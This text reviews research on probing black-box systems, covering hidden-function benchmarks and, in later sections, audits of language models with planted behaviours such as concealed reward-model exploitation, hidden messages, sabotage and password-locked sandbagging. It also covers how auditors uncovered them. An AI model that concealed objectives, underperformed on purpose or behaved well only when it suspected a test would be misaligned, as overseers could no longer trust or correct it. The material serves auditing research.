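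But benchmarks may also use the wrong tasks for a particular user. Itzhak and colleagues used language models to rewrite coding problems for four invented users and to judge the answers from each user's point of view. For the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o in only 9% of comparisons on the original problems, but in 94% on the versions rewritten for that user. Rewriting the problems without a particular user in mind made almost no difference, with GPT-5.1 winning 8%. This suggests that people who test models on their own tasks can have good reason to disagree with a benchmark, although no human beginners judged these answers.

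Vibe-testing therefore has an advantage over a contest for biased outputs for choosing a model. The tasks people test resemble the ones they will later give the model, if they pick typical tasks and not just hard or amusing ones. They still need to test enough tasks.

### The case for specialist investigators

The people in these studies had little time to learn how a particular model behaves. Some AI safety researchers think a few people should specialise in this, spending months investigating language models through their inputs and outputs alone. They compare research on a model's internals to neuroscience, and argue the field also needs an equivalent of experimental psychology. Someone who knew a model well might be able to think of situations that would lead it to behave badly, and its developers could then train it not to. The work could also attract people who are analytical and interested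 in language but do not enjoy mathematics or programming.

These specialists would ask narrower questions than most users do. One suggestion is to measure how much less reliably a model repeats a name from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier than one from 50 tokens earlier. An investigator has to vary the distance, keep everything else the same and run many trials. People who generalise from one output could learn a lot from running such tests repeatedly.

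One objection is that the knowledge soon goes out of date. The proposal dates from the time of GPT-3, and knowing in detail how that model struggled with arithmetic would be of little use to someone testing a model in 2026. Supporters reply that the methods remain useful even when the facts are outdated, and that models of similar ability probably have much in common. This is a reasonable defence of practice in general, but it makes a long study of any one model harder to justify. Another objection is that academic researchers already study language models' behaviour, so specialists would have to find things that existing methods miss.

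Deception is a more fundamental problem, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would give an investigator the same answers as one that always behaves well. Practice might help the investigator write prompts that look less like tests, but good answers to those prompts would not prove that the model always behaves well. This problem does not apply to faults that a model does not try to hide, which include most of the biases that users have reported.

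It is also unclear how investigators would know whether they were improving. Scoring their predictions would show whether they were getting better at anticipating the model's answers, but only for the questions they thought to ask. After a year of practice, an investigator could predict nearly every answer to those questions and still miss a behaviour that another question would have triggered.

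## People and AI systems compared at identifying hidden functions

Researchers can build the system themselves so that they can tell what an investigator has missed. They write a program that hides a function, a fixed rule that turns each input into an output. An investigator submits inputs, sees the outputs, and then must predict the outputs for new inputs or state the rule. The researchers can give the same functions to people and language models.

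### One function, two sequences of probes

One such function shifts each letter of a word forward in the alphabet. The letter that is earliest in the alphabet moves one place, the next earliest two places, and so on. Given "fmt", the function returns "gow", because f moves one place, m two and t three. An investigator who sees this could easily think the shift depends on a letter's position in the word.

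In a bad sequence, the investigator next tries "abc", "bdhk" and "aeiou". The function returns "bdf", "cfko" and "bglsz", which all fit the idea about position. But each word's letters are in alphabetical order, so a letter's position always matches its alphabetical rank among the word's letters, and testing more words of this kind would not reveal the mistake.

A good sequence starts with the same word but needs only two more:

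| Probe | Output | Shifts | Explanations that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| fmt | gow | 1, 2, 3 | Position in the word, a fixed shift for each letter, or alphabetical rank |
| tfm | wgo | 3, 1, 2 | A fixed shift for each letter, or alphabetical rank |
| tfmb | xhpc | 4, 2, 3, 1 | Alphabetical rank |

The second probe only rearranges the letters. The third adds a letter from early in the alphabet, which raises the shift of all the other letters by one. The investigator would still need to test a word with a repeated letter to find out how the function handles ties.

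The function comes from BBQ-Bench, a set of 20 hidden functions that Wu, Zhang and Zhang built during a research programme in autumn 2025. When they tested GPT-4.1 on this function, it chose much the same poor sequence of inputs, submitting strings in alphabetical order until its 19th query. That query was out of order, and the output contradicted the model's rule, but the model did not mention the contradiction in its notes. Varying the inputs helps little if the investigator doesn't check each output against a prediction.

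GPT-5.1, a stronger model, had similar trouble with a function that counts the letters later in the alphabet than all their neighbours. Early on it concluded that only repetition mattered, so it submitted strings with many a's and b's. After 100 queries, its main hypothesis was that the output was related to "ab". The function counts both b's in "abab", where "ab" also occurs twice. Testing "acb" would have distinguished the function from this hypothesis, because the function counts the c even though "ab" does not occur.

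### Students and models on BBQ-Bench

Half of the BBQ-Bench functions take numbers and half take strings of letters. In each round, a model submitted queries, wrote up to 300 words of notes and predicted the outputs for a set of test inputs. It could run Python code. It solved the task if it got every test input right within 30 rounds on number functions or 20 on string functions. Twelve first-year MIT students attempted the same functions.

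Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, succeeding in 74 of 80 attempts (92.5%), with four attempts at each function. GPT-5.1 and many of the other models also scored higher than the students, while the Claude models scored lower. The scores for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are rough because those models attempted each function only twice.

Students described what they thought the function was, while models predicted its outputs for test inputs. This gave the models an advantage, because the test inputs could reveal the rule. In one task, the function checked whether a string contained "ab". GPT-5.1's leading idea was about repeated letters until it saw the test inputs, many of which contained "ab", and then it switched to the right rule. But a model had to get every prediction right, while a person marking a student's description may have forgiven a small error. No group of students answered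 by prediction, so there is no way to tell how much of the models' lead came from the format.

Gemini 3 Pro also used few queries, needing half as many as the next-best model to solve 60% of the tasks. When the function was 1 for numbers above 58 and 0 otherwise, it identified that there was a single threshold and then bisected to find it. It found 3a − 10b + 5c in three queries and a cubic formula in four, one query for each unknown coefficient.

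The number of queries needed depends on what the investigator assumes. If the investigator assumes the coefficients are small whole numbers, one query is enough for the first formula. With a = 1, b = 1,000 and c = 1,000,000, the answer is 4,990,003, which is 5 million minus 10 thousand plus 3, so the coefficients of a, b and c are 3, −10 and 5. But if the hidden function also added the product of a and b, three queries that each set two of the inputs to zero would not reveal it, because the product would be zero every time.

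More queries did not always help. On the letter-shifting function, GPT-4.1 found the rule in four of ten runs of up to 20 queries. In another 200 runs, Wu and colleagues gave it only a few sample inputs and outputs, and it guessed the rule 13 times (6.5%). At that rate, 20 fresh guesses would include a correct one about 74% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extra data distracted the model with patterns that did not generalise. Ten runs are too few to be sure, and fresh guesses help only if the investigator can tell which one is right. Still, a person who is stuck might benefit from setting the latest results aside, thinking of a new rule and checking it against all the results so far.

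### People ahead on most of ORACLE

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, report nearly the opposite result. Their benchmark, ORACLE, has 96 hidden functions of six types: computer code, logic circuits, moving objects, ciphers, puzzles and opponents in games. In one setting, called 10@1, the investigator has ten turns to explore and then one attempt at each test question. The other setting, 20@2, allows twenty turns and two attempts.

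The human participants were undergraduate and graduate students of mathematics, physics and computer science at leading universities. Yin and colleagues do not say how many took part. To save money, they gave participants only a few functions of some types.

| Type | Functions people tried | People, 10@1 | Best model, 10@1 | People, 20@2 | Best model, 20@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, easy | 3 | 96% | 78% | 100% | 98% |
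| Code, hard | 2 | 3% | 53% | 21% | 76% |
| Circuits, easy | 3 | 67% | 70% | 100% | 93% |
| Circuits, hard | 3 | 67% | 47% | 67% | 83% |
| Physics, easy | All | 100% | 62% | 100% | 65% |
| Physics, hard | 5 | 100% | 27% | 100% | 13% |
| Ciphers, easy | All | 100% | 64% | 100% | 61% |
| Ciphers, hard | 3 | 67% | 0% | 67% | 13% |
| Puzzles, easy | All | 100% | 83% | 100% | 98% |
| Puzzles, hard | All | 100% | 36% | 100% | 67% |
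| Games, easy | All | 88% | 79% | 98% | 83% |
| Games, hard | 4 | 65% | 35% | 100% | 52% |

People did better than AI systems on most types of function but far worse on hard code. In the code tasks, the program runs an algorithm, and the investigator chooses its input and asks for the values of its variables at certain points. The investigator is then tested on predicting such values for new inputs. The hard algorithms include heapsort, a sorting method that takes a person a long time to follow by hand. Language models have probably also seen many of these algorithms in training. But people tried only two hard code functions, so the gap might have been much smaller with two different ones.

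Yin and colleagues write that people did significantly better on all five other types, but the best model was ahead in two of the four comparisons on circuits. They acknowledge that the benchmark lacks a statistical analysis. Where people tried three functions, a score of 67% may only mean that they solved two of them.

The scores also depend on skills other than choosing good inputs. Extra turns did not improve the models' results on physics, which Yin and colleagues attribute mainly to poor calculation. A model could observe a pendulum at the right moments and still miscalculate its later position.

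Turn counts are better evidence of how people probed. People solved a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same amount, in one turn. A single input containing the whole alphabet is enough to solve any cipher that always replaces a given letter in the same way. The models often used all their turns testing one letter at a time. But some turn counts are unreliable. People reportedly needed about 15 turns to find four hidden words in one hard puzzle, which is difficult to reconcile with their perfect score on all the hard puzzles after ten turns.

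An experiment without people gives better evidence that the models chose inputs poorly. Three models worked on circuits and ciphers under two conditions, seeing either each answer immediately or all the answers after the last query. Their scores were about the same in both conditions, which suggests they made little use of earlier answers when choosing the next input.

In one example, o4-mini explored a circuit with eight inputs by switching on mostly one input at a time. Yin and colleagues call this inefficient, although they recommend almost the same sequence in their appendix and say it is enough for simple circuits. It is not enough even for a single AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are on, because switching on one input at a time gives 0 whichever two inputs the gate is connected to. Starting with every input on and switching off one at a time would identify the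 two inputs. Changing one thing at a time works only from the right starting point, as with the job and the guarantor in the loan example.

Several differences could explain why the models led on BBQ-Bench and people led on most of ORACLE. The BBQ-Bench models were newer and could run code. The ORACLE participants included graduate students in relevant subjects, while the MIT students were in their first year. The two benchmarks also used different functions. Neither result therefore supports a general claim that people or models are better at identifying hidden functions.

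### How students chose their inputs

In *Mystery Functions*, Huang (2020) recorded every input that students submitted while working out functions such as the average or median of a list. These records show how the students tested each function, which scores alone do not. The participants were 80 software engineering students at Brown University and more than 60 students from psychology courses at Indiana University. They could submit as many inputs as they liked. When they thought they knew the function, they wrote it down and predicted three outputs. If they got one wrong, they could return to testing.

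The students tended to make each new list by slightly editing the last one. Huang counted the numbers that a student had added, removed or replaced between one list and the next, and grouped consecutive lists made with the same kind of edit. In 77% of these groups, the edit involved no more than two changes. The most common edit was replacing one number, and the second most common was adding one. On average, students made about two lists in a row with the same kind of edit before switching to another.

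Huang takes this as evidence of a systematic method. The small edits resemble the loan auditor's method of changing one field at a time, but the lists were often short, so even unrelated lists might differ by only a few numbers. Huang also doesn't report whether students who made smaller or more regular edits were more likely to find the function.

Most students took the quiz only once. Among those who took it more than once, about 60% of the inputs came before the first attempt, so they did much of their exploring before learning they were wrong.

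Some functions were much harder to identify than others that looked similar. The table shows the share of intelligible answers that were completely correct.

| Function | Brown | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a list | 87% | 73% |
| Median of a list | 70% | 15% |

When the function was the median, 16% of the answers from Brown and 23% of those from Indiana described the average instead. The opposite mistake was less common, at 7% and 4%. A student who tries 1, 2, 3 and then 2, 4, 6 can't tell the two functions apart, because the average and median of evenly spaced numbers are equal. Changing the 3 in the first list to 30 distinguishes them, since the median stays at 2 but the average rises to 11. This is also a small edit, so the size of an edit matters less than whether the competing functions give different results.

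### Whether a model's queries help another learner

Inputs that help the investigator who chose them may not help others. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving other learners the inputs GPT-4o had chosen. The hidden functions were short list-processing programs, rules for which strings of letters are allowed, and a formula for how much someone values a collection of goods.

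GPT-4o saw ten random examples and then chose up to 50 queries. It did better this way than with random examples alone, which stopped helping after about ten. In one task, the allowed strings had some A's, the same number of B's and twice as many C's. GPT-4o tried strings that broke this pattern, such as one A, one B and four C's, and used the rejections to work out how the counts were related.

Geng and colleagues then gave GPT-4o's queries and their answers to a Bayesian learner, a program that assigns probabilities to many candidate rules and updates them after each answer. Because the program makes good use of whatever data it gets, it can measure how informative the queries are apart from GPT-4o's own reasoning. The queries were "not universally more informative" to the program than random examples, so GPT-4o's gains did not come simply from finding better data.

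A copy of GPT-4o that only saw the queries and answers did worse on all three kinds of function than the copy that chose the queries, much as yoked partners did in the experiments with people. Llama 3.3 70B also learned less from GPT-4o's queries than from its own.

This does not prove that choosing the queries was what helped, because the first copy also wrote an analysis between queries, which the second copy did not see. When GPT-4o chose its own queries, writing an analysis between them raised its score from 43.4 to 50.8 on the list programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 on the strings. A fairer comparison would have the second copy write its own analysis after every few examples.

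### Confirmation bias in language models

Most of Wason's students announced a wrong rule after testing only numbers that fitted it. Jhaveri and colleagues adapted his task for language models, using many hidden rules instead of one. Each game began with three numbers that fitted four different rules. The numbers −9, 55 and −71, for example, are all odd, have the largest in the middle, mix positive and negative, and include a multiple of three. The model had to find out which of the four was the hidden rule without being told what the four were. It alternated between stating a guess and testing three new numbers, 45 times each.

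Jhaveri and colleagues tested 11 setups, including three models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In every setup, most tests fitted the model's current guess. The share that did not ranged from 12% to 42%. The share of games solved ranged from 6% to 73%, but a game counted as solved if any guess was right, even one the model later abandoned. This scoring is generous, because an auditor has to know which guess to report.

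Two instructions based on research with people reduced the bias. One told the model to pick a feature of an example and test numbers with the opposite feature, as Branchini and colleagues had taught people to do. The other asked for two rules, one for DAX and one for MED, as in Tweney's version of the task. The table gives the average share of games solved.

| Setups | No extra instruction | Opposites | Two rules |
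|---|---|---|---|
| Six with step-by-step reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Telling models to think of opposites helped those that reasoned step by step, and helped the others a little. Telling them to look for two rules also helped the models that reasoned step by step, but made the others' results worse on average.

The bias explains only part of the failures. Setups that ran more tests on inputs their current guess excluded generally solved more games. But when Jhaveri and colleagues turned on step-by-step reasoning in the model Qwen3-32B, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% even though the share of such tests fell from a third to an eighth. Better reasoning about the answers can evidently make up for a narrower choice of tests. Jhaveri and colleagues also chose mostly broad hidden rules, and Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests work worst for broad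 rules.

Training reduced the bias too. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on tests that the same models had proposed when told to think of opposites. Afterwards, the models did about as well without the instruction as they had with it. They also improved on a different task, finding which objects switch on a machine, though less than when they were given the instruction directly for that task.

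*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a more recent set of rule-discovery games, used language models both to play and to judge whether each test fitted the rule. As in the earlier work, a higher share of positive tests strongly predicted failure. Mistakes by the judging model made almost no difference.

### Tidy functions and trained models

The models compared with people included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and o3, the strongest model overall on ORACLE, and newer models have since replaced them. Scores on BBQ-Bench rose quickly within six months, so people's lead on most of ORACLE may already have shrunk or disappeared. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) is a new test in which AI agents construct probes to learn a hidden rule before they make decisions. One kind of rule adds up weighted inputs, and another checks the inputs in order of priority and uses the first one that reaches its threshold.

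These functions are still much simpler than a trained model's decision rule. Someone wrote each one as a single line or a short program, so an investigator who finds a simple rule that fits varied inputs has good reason to believe it. A trained model may follow a simple rule for most inputs but not for the rest, and there may be no short description of everything it does. As in the loan example, an investigator who bisects could then find the main threshold and miss the exception. Geng and colleagues' functions also always gave the same answer to the same input, whereas a chatbot's answer can change between attempts or when the wording changes slightly.

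## Audits of models with a deliberately planted behaviour

When researchers plant a behaviour in a language model, they can count how many auditors miss it, which was impossible in the observed audits of chatbots and Google Images. If a developer plants the loan model's postal exclusion without telling the auditors, the share who report it directly measures their success.

This measure covers only the planted behaviour. Language models also have faults that nobody planted, and an auditor who correctly reports one of those can still score zero. Researchers also need to include some models with nothing planted, because otherwise an auditor who said every model had a planted behaviour would get a perfect score.

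### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a test of this kind at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how they planted the behaviour, which concerned reward models. These are AI systems that stand in for human raters by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. A chatbot can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes by giving answers that score well but that people don't want.

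The researchers made up 52 such mistakes, including giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents that presented the mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of scoring well and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit why it behaved this way.

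Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After some open-ended investigation, they were told one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams correctly attributed the behaviour to errors in reward models and identified the 52 behaviours.

The auditors' probes gave them grounds for suspicion. They chatted with the model and noted odd responses, such as a sushi recipe that included chocolate. When they asked it to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also tried prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. When those words looked like private notes about what not to mention, the model sometimes went on to mention reward models.

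Probes like these are a slow way to compile the full list because, as with hidden exceptions in a decision rule, finding one behaviour gives almost no clue to the next. Some of the other behaviours were unrelated to chocolate, such as recommending films and writing numbers with needless decimal places.

The teams that succeeded got the list through the training data. They had a sample of the data, and a very small part of it was the documents about reward models. Once they found those documents, they could read the list there or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. One researcher on the best-performing team found the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into parts that people can try to interpret.

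Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar to that sentence worked just as well as the sparse autoencoder for finding the documents. When the starting point was an omelette recipe with chocolate in it, the same kind of search found only more recipes, while the sparse autoencoder also showed activity related to reward-model biases.

### The team with black-box access

The fourth team, which had only black-box access and no training data, failed. This is weak evidence that access matters, because if access made no difference and one of four equally good teams failed, it would be this one a quarter of the time. The team lacked both the training data and the model's internals, so we can't tell from its result which absence mattered more. The missing data is the likelier explanation, since the other teams relied so heavily on the training documents.

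Black-box methods could extract some of the hidden information. According to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Marks and colleagues gave the model an unfinished description of an assistant's strange behaviour to complete, and 11.4% of the completions revealed information about the biases. Ten attempts would therefore have a 70% chance of revealing something. Making the model write the user's next message worked in 1.2% of samples, so the same chance would take about 100 attempts. However, many chat interfaces allow neither method, and one mention of reward models would still leave most of the 52 biases unidentified.

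Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues made a copy of the model by training Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, on the same documents but changing the later stages of training. After they trained the copy to resist questioning, each method revealed the objective at most a tiny fraction of the time. They did not ask human teams to audit the copy, so a skilled team might still find another way. But the success of a black-box method evidently depends on how the developer hid the behaviour, which an auditor cannot know in advance.

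### Fourteen behaviours and an AI investigator

A single planted objective cannot show which kinds of behaviour auditors tend to miss. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 behaviours, making 56 models. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations that displayed it or documents that described it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

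Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in a large share of conversations, while others appear only in particular contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests it is producing synthetic data.

The auditor in these tests was an AI system, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results do not measure how well people audit models. It could talk to the target model and, in most conditions, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. This rule is generous, since a human auditor would not get credit for one correct guess out of ten.

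The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone. The table gives its success rate when it could also get text from the model in one of three other ways, either writing the prompts itself or having a second AI system write 20 or 100 at a time.

| Additional method | Investigator writes the prompts | Second AI writes them in bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Model continues a piece of plain text | about 35% | 58.0% |
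| Model writes the user's next message | about 35% | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | about 35% | 51.6% |

These methods didn't help the investigator when it had to write the prompts, partly because it made little use of them. In two-thirds of the runs in which it could have the model continue plain text, it never did. Writing prompts in bulk solved this problem but used many more queries. The 25,000-token limit applied to the investigator's own writing, not to the number of queries, so the table doesn't show which approach finds more per query. The comparison between AdaTest and handwritten tests had the same weakness.

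Tools that examined or altered the model's internals helped less. The five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models planted with documents and given the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training. One of these tools, which pushed the model towards honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3%. The model often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort following them up.

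### Which behaviours the investigator missed

The investigator reliably detected flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond just by talking to the model. It did much worse on some other behaviours unless it had the right tool. In the table, "prepared conversations" are 50 conversations that Petri, a separate auditing program, had held with the model, based on a fixed list of 106 starting instructions. The last two rows cover only models whose behaviour was planted with documents and that were given the weaker training against confession.

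| Planted behaviour | Conversation alone | With an additional tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64, prepared conversations |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, prepared conversations |
| Is sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16, plain text in bulk |
| Gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback | Rarely | 15 of 16, user messages in bulk |

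The prepared conversations helped with one behaviour and hurt with another, and across all 14 they lowered success slightly, to 30.9%. Most of the conversations gave the model an opportunity for serious sabotage, which had little to do with the planted behaviours. After reading the summaries, the investigator probed the model about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of these runs it used its probes to test ideas from the summaries. An auditor who starts from someone else's test results may similarly stop looking for anything those tests did not cover.

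Sheshadri and colleagues explain in a summary of the work that an investigator cannot identify a behaviour it never sees. One model praises Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. Making the model write the user's messages exposed this behaviour. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

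This method replaced a blind search with a specific lead, but it may have worked only because of how the researchers planted the behaviour. The training conversations featured users from Anthropic, and the model reproduced them. A bias a model picked up another way might not leave such an obvious clue.

Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but misunderstood it. One model's planted behaviour was to become more and more excitable as a conversation went on. The summaries of the prepared conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

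### People and AI auditors on the same models

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no controlled experiment that asked people and AI systems to find the same planted behaviours and reported time, cost and success for both. Two exercises at Anthropic come close.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave an AI agent the model that the four human teams had investigated. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internals. It solved the game only 13% of the time, and it tended to stick to an early hypothesis. To counter this, the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent.

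All three human teams with training data succeeded. If each team had a 42% chance, all three would have succeeded only about 7% of the time, so the people were probably better at this task than the pooled agents of 2025. But three teams and one hidden objective are not enough to show how much better, or whether people would also do better with other behaviours.

The other exercise tested a person and an AI agent working together. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two versions without this training. The agent ran about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher then read its reports and some of the conversations, and correctly classified all five models within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores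 pointed to only one of the three saboteurs.

The agent had already found the evidence against the other two. It had flagged most of the incriminating conversations individually, but they were lost among thousands of others when it calculated averages and wrote its summary. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. The researcher therefore mainly interpreted the outputs, while the agent did most of the probing.

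The test was unusually hard for the agent in one respect, because the two models without sabotage training behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. Compared with a released model, all three saboteurs would have stood out on average scores alone. The test was easy in other respects, because the saboteurs had no training in concealment and the researcher who read the conversations does the same job in Anthropic's real audits.

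People did much worse against models built to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internals, and classified only one of the five correctly. Calling all five honest would have got three right. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, the team got two right. The study did not test whether an AI auditor would have done better.

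### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its internal representations, whereas a naturally occurring fault may be more spread out. In the reward-model game, a handful of documents contained everything the auditors needed to know, and Anthropic warns that real audits may have no such documents. The auditors also knew that something was wrong with the model, which is seldom certain in practice.

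Developers who plant a behaviour often train the model to hide it, which nobody does for a fault that arises by accident. Taylor and colleagues say this may have made their models harder to detect than ones that learned to underperform unintentionally. They also point out that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to write out its reasoning about when to do so, which removes one possible source of evidence. However, a model that decided on its own to deceive its auditors might adapt to their methods, which could make it harder to catch than any model with a planted behaviour.

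Planting a behaviour in a model can also damage its other abilities. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The training had taught the models to answer only yes or no, and one gave no reason when asked to explain a decision, which made it harder to audit. The models' average score for chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's.

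Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with a different training method, which preserved more of the models' general abilities. Where those abilities improved most, one of the internal tools also got better at recovering the rule. An auditor's success can therefore change even when the planted rule stays the same.

In one set of AuditBench's training data, about 11% of the examples taught the model to produce a user's message instead of an answer. Some models began adding invented user replies to the end of their answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues noticed this, corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an investigator who reported the invented replies would have received no credit, even though the fault was real.

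They answer the wider objection by testing auditing tools on models trained in several ways, because nobody knows which way best resembles future faults. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs when the behaviour was planted with documents and the model had the weaker training against confession, but in 22.2% when the behaviour was planted with example conversations and the model had the stronger training. Tools that helped on the easier models often made results worse on the harder ones, so a benchmark with only one kind of model could lead people to choose the wrong tool.

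But researchers planted the behaviour in all four versions, so comparing them cannot show how closely any of them resembles a natural fault. A third AI agent from the 2025 Anthropic work found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the conversations it produced. It also found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, and Anthropic later described them in the model's published safety documentation. However, there is no complete list of Claude 4's unplanted behaviours to compare these findings with.
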